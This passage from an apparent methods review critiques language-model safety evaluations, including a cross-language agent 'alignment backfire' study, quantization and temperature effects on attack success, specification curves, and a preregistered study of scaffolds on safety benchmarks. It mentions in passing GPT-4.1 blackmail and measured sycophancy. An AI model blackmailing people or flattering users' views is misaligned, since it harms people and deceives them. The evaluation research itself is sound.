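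The interaction between framing and conversation format is significant in percentage points but not in log-odds. A view that conflicted with the evidence raised the unsafe rate from 8.2% to 21.2% when the questions came separately, and from 2.2% to 8.1% in one conversation. These are increases of 13 and 6 points, and a simple calculation from the published counts gives p ≈ 0.03 for the difference between them. The paper reports only the test in log-odds, where the effect was slightly larger within a conversation (an odds ratio of 4.0, compared with 3.0) but the difference was not significant (p = 0.57).

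The scoring is also open to doubt, because the judge evidently applied one rule more broadly than its wording. The rubric counts promotional content for unproven therapies as a critical failure, which automatically makes a conversation unsafe. Of 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 had this one. But only 55 conversations about alternative treatments were unsafe, so at least 50 of the promotional failures must have involved evidence-based treatments. The totals are not enough to tell how much this changed each cell's results. The human check of the judge does not help much, since it included only two conversations that people rated unsafe.

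### A safety instruction in two languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports that a safety instruction had opposite effects in English and Japanese. In each of 150 simulations, ten agents running on the same language model held a 15-turn conversation as residents of a facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. The instruction told agents to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied the share of agents that received it from 0% to 100%.

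The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which rises with the share of utterances that contain private thoughts or sexual content and falls with the share that contain protective language. Increasing the number of instructed agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire". Testing only in English would have led to the conclusion that the instruction makes groups of agents safer.

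The difference between the languages is better supported than the harm in Japanese. If each effect compares two cells of 15 simulations, the gap of 2.6 standard deviations is more than four standard errors from zero. The p-value for the Japanese increase alone is 0.038, above the 0.025 threshold of a simple Bonferroni correction for two tests. Under the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which the paper uses, the increase is significant only if every other comparison in the family is too.

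The scale of the index is unclear. The paper reports standardizing the measurements within each combination of condition and language. Taken literally, that would make the average index zero in every combination and leave no effect to report, so the actual calculation must have been different. The index also counts private thoughts as pathological, so it would rise if instructed agents in Japanese wrote more of their thoughts in parentheses, even if they treated each other no differently.

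The paper also contradicts itself about whether the instruction was translated or stayed in English in every condition. If it stayed in English, the Japanese agents were instructed in one language and conversed in another, which could explain the reversal.

Later studies in the paper support a narrower claim. In 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instruction lowered the index in eight languages and raised it or had no effect in the other eight, and the interaction between instruction and language was significant (p = 0.0003). In 80 simulations with three models, the improvement in English appeared in all three, but the backfire in Japanese appeared in only one. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the text lists registrations only for the second, third and fourth, so the original reversal was a discovery that the later studies followed up, not a registered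 prediction.

### Quantization and temperature

Some pairs of factors do not interact harmfully, even when there is reason to expect it. A company may quantize a model to save money, which stores its weights less precisely, and also run it at a higher temperature. Each change could weaken the model's safeguards, and together they might do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested this with nine models, three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They covered 161 of the 162 combinations and collected about 2,000 responses for each.

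Their index of compounding is positive when the combination does more harm than the sum of the separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative. Adding up the results of one-factor tests would therefore have been close to the truth or overestimated the harm, whereas it would have underestimated blackmail by GPT-4.1.

If the index is a difference in attack success rates, the largest positive value could easily be chance. At success rates around 20%, an interaction estimated from four cells of 2,000 independent responses has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The highest of some 90 such estimates would often reach 4.5 points with no real compounding. The most negative value is too far below zero to be chance, so the two factors do interact in some models, but in the safer direction. Using log-odds would not reveal compounding either. When two factors each raise a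 rate that stays below 50%, effects that add in log-odds produce a larger combined increase than effects that add in percentage points, so the shortfall would grow.

In vulnerable models, raising the temperature made responses to the same request much less consistent, even when the average success rate of attacks barely changed. This matches Larsen's finding that refusals change between runs.

The effect of quantization also depended on the model. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization, it raised attack success from 18.5% to 36.0%.

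## Reporting every defensible specification

Even a preregistered result may depend on one arbitrary choice in the plan. A multiverse analysis checks for this by running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size, and researchers can test the whole set against what chance would produce. Both methods come from the social sciences, where researchers usually reanalyze a single dataset. With language models, they can also collect new outputs for every prompt and model they include.

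### Multiverse analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using data from Durante and colleagues, who had reported that fertility made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious (p = 0.012 in the first of two studies). Durante's team had to make at least five choices to get from the raw answers to that test.

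| Choice | Options in the first study |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 |
| Which women count as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 |

Steegen et al. took options from other papers by Durante's team where they could, so that the team would find it hard to call them unreasonable. The options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent. For example, some excluded women based on the cycle length they reported but predicted their next period from a length computed from dates. Steegen et al. dropped all sixty and ran the original test on the datasets from the other 120. Only seven gave a significant result, including the one that Durante's team had published.

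In the second study, 42% of 210 combinations gave a significant result for religiosity, and 49% gave one for social attitudes. The result for social attitudes depended mainly on how the analysis classified women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". It was nearly always significant when they counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship.

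A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse. Preregistration would not have helped. The plan would have fixed one reading of the ambiguous answer, and readers would not have known that the other gave a different result. Similarly, if a sycophancy result depends on whether partial agreement counts as giving in, the researcher needs a scoring rule that separates partial agreement from giving in.

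### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a standard plot and a test of the whole set in their 2015 working paper *Specification Curve*, published in 2020 as *Specification curve analysis*. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are too similar to count as two choices. If the list is too long to run in full, a random sample of a few thousand specifications is enough.

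The top panel of the plot shows every estimate from smallest to largest. The bottom panel marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see which choices occur mostly among the smallest or largest estimates.

One of their examples is a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications, and the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 were significant, and changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made its result nonsignificant.

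To see how many specifications would be significant if the names had no effect, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeated this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so p = 425/500 = 0.85. They also tested two findings from an experiment in which employers received fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names.

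| Summary of the curve | Feminine names cause more deaths | Black names get fewer callbacks | Black names gain less from a better résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 3.1 points (p < 0.002) | 2.0 points (p = 0.030) |
| Results in the predicted direction | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) |
| Predicted direction and significant | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

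Agreement between specifications can be weak evidence of an effect, as the second row shows. Nearly 99% of the hurricane results pointed the same way, but agreement at least that strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The specifications use the same data, so a chance pattern in the data pushes most of them in the same direction.

The test also works for a sycophancy experiment that asks each question both with and without pressure. For each question, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the "pressure" and "no pressure" labels, and applies the same swap in every specification. This keeps the specifications as closely related as they were in the real data. If nine of 12 specifications are significant in the real data, and 20 of 1,000 shuffled datasets have nine or more significant specifications, p = 0.02.

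A significant result for the whole curve is evidence that the treatment has an effect under at least some specifications. It does not show that the effect is general, since a strong effect in a few specifications could make the whole curve significant.

### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. The standard index is the change in the estimates divided by the change in the number. If people who see 100 give a median estimate of 200, and people who see 500 give 360, the index is (360 − 200)/(500 − 100) = 0.4. Typical values for people are 0.3–0.6.

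Vaccaro measured anchoring in language models under every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | In a comparison, embedded in the text or incidental |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Outliers | Include or exclude |

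The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, well beyond the human range. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro adds that a researcher could even present consistent results from three models as a robustness check. Nine models form 84 possible groups of three, so some groups may well agree by luck.

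Vaccaro presents the curve as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. The range alone would not support one, because the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates are far apart even if the true effect is the same throughout. The two outlier rules presumably use the same outputs, which leaves 1,215 separate sets of outputs. If the true index were 0.4 in every set and each estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the lowest estimate would be about −0.3 and the highest about 1.1. Running each specification several times would show how much of the spread is noise.

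### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models to simulate people's survey answers. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) tested how much the results depend on the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples. They ran 2,592 cells, covering six models and 600 specifications, on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters.

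They measured the importance of each choice with η² (eta squared), the share of the variance that it accounts for:

η² = sum of squares for the choice / total sum of squares

Suppose two models show partisan gaps of 10 and 14 points under one framing, and 20 and 28 points under another. The four gaps average 18, and their squared distances from 18 add up to 184. The averages for the two framings are 12 and 24, each 6 points from 18. Each framing covers two of the four gaps, so the sum of squares for framing is 2 × 6² + 2 × 6² = 144, and its η² is 144/184 = 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the model, and the remaining 0.02 is the interaction between framing and model.

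On gun control, framing had the largest effect (η² = 0.160), followed by the model (η² = 0.065; p = 0.008 for the difference). On the other two questions, the model had the largest effect. If only the six choices were varied, their separate effects would explain less than half the variance on gun control, and interactions and variation between runs would explain the rest.

These shares also depend on the options tested. Adding one strangely worded question would raise the share for framing, and adding an outdated model would raise the share for the model.

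The partisan difference was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications. A shuffling test put the threshold for chance at about 49%. That threshold seems low because, unless many results were ties, about half would point in the expected direction on average even with no real difference. The hurricane example shows that related specifications can agree far more often than that by chance.

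The direction was stable, but on the well-posed questions the gap between simulated partisans was 1.71–2.17 times the gap in the ANES. A specification curve cannot reveal an error that all its specifications share, so researchers also need an outside standard. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* likewise compares 252 configurations of simulated respondents with human data. This lets researchers judge specifications by their accuracy instead of counting them all equally.

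### Two questions about the same results

A multiverse that crosses every choice has the same cells as a full factorial experiment. Researchers use a factorial analysis of those cells to find which factors change the outcome, but they use a specification curve to check whether one effect, such as that of social pressure, persists when the other choices change. The hypothetical harm rates below can be used for both.

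| Wording | Scoring | No pressure | Pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keywords | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| 1 | Judge model | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 2 | Keywords | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| 2 | Judge model | 30% | 32% | +2 points |

Scoring has by far the largest main effect, at 20 points, but it doesn't change the effect of pressure. Wording has a main effect of only 4 points, but changing it reduces the effect of pressure from 10 points to 2. A researcher who ranked the choices by their main effects would therefore worry about scoring, when wording matters more to the estimated effect of pressure. Apart from noise, the spread of a specification curve comes from interactions between the treatment and the other choices.

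A factorial analysis that varies both the wording and the judge should keep their effects separate when it discusses causes, because changing the wording can change what the model does, while changing the judge changes only how that behavior is measured.

*IPMAN* (2026) draws a related distinction between estimate-centric readings of a multiverse, which focus on the results, and specification-centric readings, which focus on the choices behind them. It argues that the usual plots are poorly suited to specification-centric readings. Researchers can report specification curves alongside a factorial design, as Gringras's study of safety benchmarks does.

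### Choices that change the question

Disagreement between specifications is a sign of fragility only if they all measure the same thing. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss Ganslmeier and Vlandas's analysis of political science research, which found large variation in results across 3.6 billion specifications. Auspurg reanalyzed it and found that many of the specifications were unjustified for any clearly stated question, and that these had produced much of the variation.

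The same problem arises with language models. Yang and colleagues' two concession rates for GPT-5.6-Luna can both be right, because 12.5% measures how often the model ends up conceding and 59.8% how often it concedes at any point. In Vaccaro's demonstration, a number mentioned incidentally may anchor the model less than a number it is asked to compare against directly, which would be a finding about when anchoring happens. Giving the model a human-like persona arguably tests how it plays a person.

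Researchers can check whether two specifications could give different results and both be correct. If so, the two belong in separate curves. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend separate analyses even when researchers are unsure whether two choices are equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but warn that such uncertainty is common and that the extra analyses burden readers. They also warn that, without preregistration, researchers could decide which choices are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result.

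### Arbitrary menus and hidden subgroups

The choice of which specifications to include also influences the summary. Suppose pressure raises harm by 10 points when measured by a well-tested judge model, but has no effect when measured by each of three crude keyword searches. The average effect is 2.5 points and the median is zero. If the researcher drops two of the searches as near-duplicates, the average and median both become 5 points, although the tested model's behavior is the same.

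Readers may also treat the share of specifications that agree as a probability. Rohrer and colleagues call this an "illusion of probability", a term from Hall and colleagues' survey of multiverse plots. An effect that appears in 90% of specifications does not therefore have a 90% chance of being real, because some specifications are better than others and many share the same errors. Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result as possible, even if only one specification produces it. This is safer but makes sense only if every included specification is justified.

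An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis and concluded that the association between adolescents' digital technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues analyzed the same datasets, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. In a safety experiment, a treatment that raises harm by 20 points in two models and has no effect in six others has a median effect of zero, but a company that deploys one of the two affected models needs the result for that model.

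### Registering the menu and the summary rule

Researchers can prevent much of this by registering every specification they plan to run before they collect data, as both Simonsohn and colleagues and Vaccaro recommend. The plan should list every wording, model, setting and scoring rule. It should also state which combinations will be left out and why, and which results will have a separate specification curve.

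The plan also needs a rule for summarizing the results. For the claim about résumé quality, the median effect was significant but the other two summaries were not, so a researcher free to choose among them could have reported either conclusion. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values as a simple first step. But the average is not a valid p-value, because when the tests are dependent and no effect exists, it can fall below 0.05 up to 10% of the time.

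Vaccaro also suggests hierarchical pooling or a worst-case summary. Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis ultimately leads to a hierarchical model. A worst-case summary suits a release decision if the researcher retests the worst specification on new questions.

Simonsohn and colleagues argue that selective reporting is harder to hide with a family of analyses than with a single one, because readers can see when a reasonable option is missing. This holds for standard choices, such as whether to exclude outliers, but nobody would notice a missing prompt wording, so researchers could still use an unreported pilot to choose which wordings to include.

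## A preregistered factorial study of safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks usually send a model one prompt and score one reply, but many companies run models inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times, pass text between the calls and produce a final answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras tested whether scaffolds change how safe models look on standard benchmarks. The study combines preregistration, a full factorial design, blinded scoring and specification curves. Gringras released a corrected version in October 2026.

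Gringras's own account of the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), traces it to an exercise in late 2024. Government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore had run the same math test on the same model and got different results. They eventually found that they had used different token limits and that their software read answers from the outputs differently.

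### Six models, four configurations, four benchmarks

Gringras tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the direct configuration, the model answered a single prompt. The other three configurations were scaffolds:

- ReAct ran the model in a loop of reasoning and actions, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
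- The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticize the answer and ask for revisions.
- Map-reduce had the model split the task into smaller questions, answer each in a separate "worker" call, and combine the answers in a last call.

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct answer, which is "unknown" if the passage does not settle the question |
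| Sycophancy | 500 | The answer that does not simply match the user's stated views |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer instead of a common misconception |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one |

The plan was for every model to answer every item in every configuration, for a total of 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. The October version keeps 60,112 of them. A fifth test, of factual knowledge about AI, served as a control and is not counted in the planned total.

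Gringras registered four hypotheses: that safety differs between configurations, that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, that it depends on the benchmark, and that safety changes steadily as scaffolds become more complex. Gringras also registered predictions for each benchmark, such as that the multi-agent critic would reduce sycophancy but make models refuse more harmless requests, and that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA.

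Gringras also registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points to distinguish harmless scaffolds from those whose harm the experiment was too noisy to detect. Two points was the smallest difference that seemed likely to affect a deployment decision. A scaffold counts as equivalent to direct use only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2. This is a much stricter test than Wu and Shi's rule, which counted any interval containing zero as no difference. However, a fixed margin doesn't account for the baseline failure rate. A drop from 98% to 96% doubles the failure rate, while a drop from 70% to 68% raises it by only 7%.

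A script extracted the chosen option from about 81% of the responses. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the rest, which came from XSTest and OR-Bench. Software first removed from these responses any traces of the scaffold and any phrase in which the model identified itself, and gave each response a random ID. The judge therefore could not favor a configuration because of its label, although the style of a response could still reveal the configuration.

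### What the averages hide

The table shows how each scaffold changed the percentage of safe responses, compared with direct use.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All responses pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one additional unsafe response for every 14 items. The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were both statistically significant (p = 0.017) but within the registered margin. The experiment was large enough to detect differences that were too small to matter under the registered plan.

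However, the equivalence holds only for the average. Of the 12 separate effects, just four were within the margin, three of them for ReAct. The multi-agent scaffold made models much worse on BBQ, but gains on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy items offset most of that loss in the pooled figure. The pooled figures also depend on benchmark size. If each benchmark counted equally, the map-reduce effect would be about −5.2 points.

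"Unsafe" also means something different in each row. On TruthfulQA it means a wrong answer to a factual question, so most of the "harm" from map-reduce is lost accuracy. The improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench is partly a general shift toward compliance. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful ones also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

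The effects varied just as much between models. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the pooled score by less than half a point, but it strongly shifted two models' scores in opposite directions.

| Model | Non-sycophantic, direct | Non-sycophantic, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
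| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

With about 500 items per cell, the 35.6-point difference between the changes in Opus's and Llama's scores is far too large to be chance. Because Opus's score fell and Llama's rose, no change of scale would remove the difference. Part of Llama's improvement could come from more random answers, since Llama started at 11% and random guessing would score 50% on items with two options. Randomness cannot explain why Opus fell from 49% to 32%.

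Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves. For half of the items, Opus's questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer to 18.7% of those items and 46.0% of the others. Llama's questions repeated such details for only a quarter of the items, and its figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. The analysis was exploratory, and the models' own outputs determined each item's group. Items on which the user's politics matter most may be the hardest to answer independently in any configuration.

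Gringras also compared how much of the variance in responses each factor accounts for. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%, a ratio of about 33. The gap is mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Under direct use, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ items but only 33.8% of sycophancy items. Scaffolds can still have large effects, but these partly cancel out in the total because they go in opposite directions. For example, map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 37.8 points.

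### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

To find the cause, Gringras traced which parts of each prompt reached the later calls. In map-reduce, the answer options reached only 0–4% of the worker calls. The last call received the original question with its options, along with answers that the workers had written without seeing those options.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* concludes from this that answer format explains the scaffold finding. As further evidence, it reports that passing the options on to the workers recovered 40–89% of the loss, and that in a separate experiment that crossed map-reduce with answer format, map-reduce made almost no difference within either format.

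The October version is more cautious. In the format experiment, every call received the full question, including any options, so it did not test what happens when a scaffold removes them. The test that restored the options covered only BBQ and TruthfulQA, so it cannot show how much of the pooled 7.3 points was due to format. A small comparison does support the general idea that lost information is the cause. On 50 BBQ items, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points. A version in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, showed its workers the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

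Losing the answer options does not always lower a score. On the AI knowledge control, which is also multiple-choice, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right on 30.9% of items, but the score fell by only 0.8 points because the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

The wording inside a scaffold also affects accuracy. In a second registered experiment, Gringras kept a chain of four calls and changed only the instructions. Telling the models to look hard for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions that the passage answered. The share of "unknown" responses to those questions rose from 9.4% under direct use to 31.6%, so the models were rejecting correct answers as biased. The same behavior may also explain why the multi-agent critic did badly on BBQ.

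Telling models to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, by up to 18.7 points in Llama. But Llama gained 10.3 of those points from the same chain of calls with neutral instructions, so extra calls can help even when the instructions don't mention misconceptions.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores

The format experiment gave five models the same items both with answer options and as open-ended questions. It added MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a second control.

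| Test | Multiple-choice score | Change when open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | +4.8 |
| AI knowledge (control) | 77.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | −9.2 |

Open-ended questions made models look about 5–20 points safer than multiple-choice questions did. On sycophancy, the gap between formats ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus, so the choice of format can change how far apart two models appear. Such estimates are also fragile. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in the earlier version, which gave the multiple-choice score as 83.0%.

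The experiment changed the scoring method along with the answer format. A script scored the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash scored the open-ended ones. If Gemini was a lenient judge, the open-ended scores would be higher even if the models behaved the same way in both formats. The scoring rules can also differ. An open-ended reply that declines to take sides may count as safe, but a multiple-choice question may not offer that option.

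*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* argues that the judge was probably not lenient, because leniency should have raised the control scores too. The October version acknowledges that this does not follow, since the judge had a different rubric for each test and could have been lenient on some and strict on others. Its abstract nevertheless attributes the gap to measurement rather than differences in underlying safety. The design cannot establish this, because seeing a sycophantic answer among the options may actually make a model more likely to choose it.

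A fairer comparison would score both formats the same way, as Hua and colleagues did when they used one judge for all their prompt templates. Gringras suggests having people rescore the open-ended replies without knowing where they came from.

### How the study departed from its plan

The largest departure was a change to the sycophancy items. When data collection began, these were questions about the model itself, such as whether it uses a particular mechanism, which test knowledge rather than sycophancy. Gringras replaced them with questions in which the user states an opinion. This was clearly an improvement, but Gringras made the change after collecting the first data, although the earlier version states that no specification changed once data collection had begun.

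Gringras also added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models, reportedly before learning which scores belonged to which configuration. This probably did little harm, because the five-model results led to the same conclusions. Gringras reported both sets of results.

The plan specified a mixed-effects logistic regression, a kind of hierarchical model in which each item has its own difficulty. The software could not fit it reliably, so Gringras used an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item. Gringras wrote in the earlier version that the two methods gave the same estimates, but withdrew the claim in the October version because there was no matching mixed-effects model to compare against.

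The most serious error was in data collection, where all 2,000 responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro on the sycophancy items came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras removed them in the October version. All three scaffolds had seemed to reduce sycophancy slightly, by 2.1–2.5 points, but after the removal only the multi-agent scaffold did. The earlier version had also used Gemini as its example of rankings reversing, because it came second on BBQ and last on sycophancy, but those results came from two different models. Checking the model name returned with each response might have caught the error immediately. The study also requested two other models under names that providers can redirect to different models, mistral-large-latest and deepseek-chat.

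Because the study was preregistered, readers can check that the ±2-point margin was set before the data existed and so was not chosen to fit the results. They can also see which predictions failed. Gringras predicted that map-reduce would have no effect on TruthfulQA, but the effect was large. The critic was expected to make models refuse more harmless requests, but it did not; in the earlier version's figures, such refusals fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, though not significantly (p = 0.12). Safety was expected to change steadily with complexity, but it stayed flat across three configurations and dropped with map-reduce.

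Preregistration did not keep the wrong items or responses from the wrong model out of the data, since the software can call a different model from the one named in the plan. Nor did it ensure that the paper described its procedures correctly. The earlier version lists ReAct's lack of tools as a deviation, but the October version says that ReAct had the three registered tools. The earlier version also describes the second registered experiment as using a fresh sample, but all 600 items were already in the main dataset, so the experiment tested new instructions on questions that had already been used. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that the format result held in 18 tests specified in advance, but according to the October version, there is no independent evidence that the rules for several of those tests predate the results.

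### Specification curves and scoring errors

The registered plan called for 1,000–2,000 specifications and a shuffling test of the whole specification curve. Gringras ran a main curve of 18 specifications and an exploratory curve of 384, but did not run the shuffling test. The two curves cover only some of the 29 analytic choices listed in the plan.

The 18 specifications combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73 (an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of a safe response). The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 and the ReAct effect in 12. In the larger set, map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of the 256 specifications that included it (91%).

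The agreement in the main curve is less impressive than it looks because every specification includes TruthfulQA, where most of the loss occurred. Some specifications drop the sycophancy items, and others drop XSTest and OR-Bench. By a rough calculation from the benchmark results, dropping TruthfulQA would shrink the pooled effect of map-reduce from −7.3 points to about −2.

The first version of the curve also used the wrong standard errors. After they were corrected, 13 of the 54 results became significant and none lost significance. Clustering usually widens standard errors, but here it mostly narrowed them because the comparisons are paired by item.

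Unreadable answers affected some models much more than others. With map-reduce, the script could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. Counting these as unsafe gives a drop of 14.7 points, while excluding them gives a drop of 10.7. For Gemini, excluding unreadable answers instead of counting them as unsafe changes the ReAct effect from −1.6 to +0.6. The rule for finding the answer mattered even more for Llama, which often reasons at length before answering. Taking the last option named in each response instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%.

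For XSTest and OR-Bench, the plan specified a judge model, but an early version of the paper used a keyword classifier to detect refusals. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Gringras went back to the registered judge and compared five exploratory findings under both methods. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. It flagged 39.3% of a set of intermediate calls as leaking information that the model should have withheld, while the judge flagged 4.4%. Classifiers of this kind tend to mistake a long, explanatory refusal for partial compliance. Preregistration helped because the plan had named the better method before anyone knew the results of either.

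A second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of the responses in a validation sample, some of which Opus had generated.

Gringras found two bugs in a side experiment on commercial agent frameworks by reading the raw prompts and responses. Neither preregistration nor the specification curves had revealed them. In one, the script that looked for a single-letter answer matched the word "I" in phrases such as "I can determine that". This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after a fix. In the other, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make models strikingly biased.

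### Whether one safety score is reliable

Developers and regulators might want to average a model's results into a single safety score. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be with a generalizability coefficient,

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error)

where σ²_model is the variance of stable differences between models, and σ²_error is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. If G is 1, models would keep their relative scores on a new set of similar tests. If it is 0, the scores say nothing about how they would compare.

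The estimated reliability was 0.251, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the stable differences and 4.5 points for the error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the true reliability could be anywhere from zero to very good. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models. Dropping the sycophancy items raises the estimate to 0.58, and restoring the mislabeled Gemini data and other excluded responses lowers it to 0.

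That last figure was the original result, and *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* takes it as proof that no overall score from these data has any reliability. The original interval reached 0.752, so that conclusion was never justified. It is the same mistake as treating a nonsignificant difference as no difference, which the equivalence margin was meant to prevent. The October version claims only that the data do not support using one combined score to decide whether to release a model. Averaging over more benchmarks might raise reliability, which Gringras projects at 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

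### One author and a tested model as builder

Gringras is the paper's only author and wrote most of the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Choices about prompt format or how to read answers may have favored Opus without anyone noticing. Opus also ran several of the scoring audits, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. The code is public, so others can check for such problems.

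Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus. The effect of map-reduce shrank from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remained highly significant, while the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were no longer significant. This rules out Opus's own scores as the source of the map-reduce result. But Opus also influenced the software that tested the other five models, and only a replication with an independently built pipeline could remove that influence.
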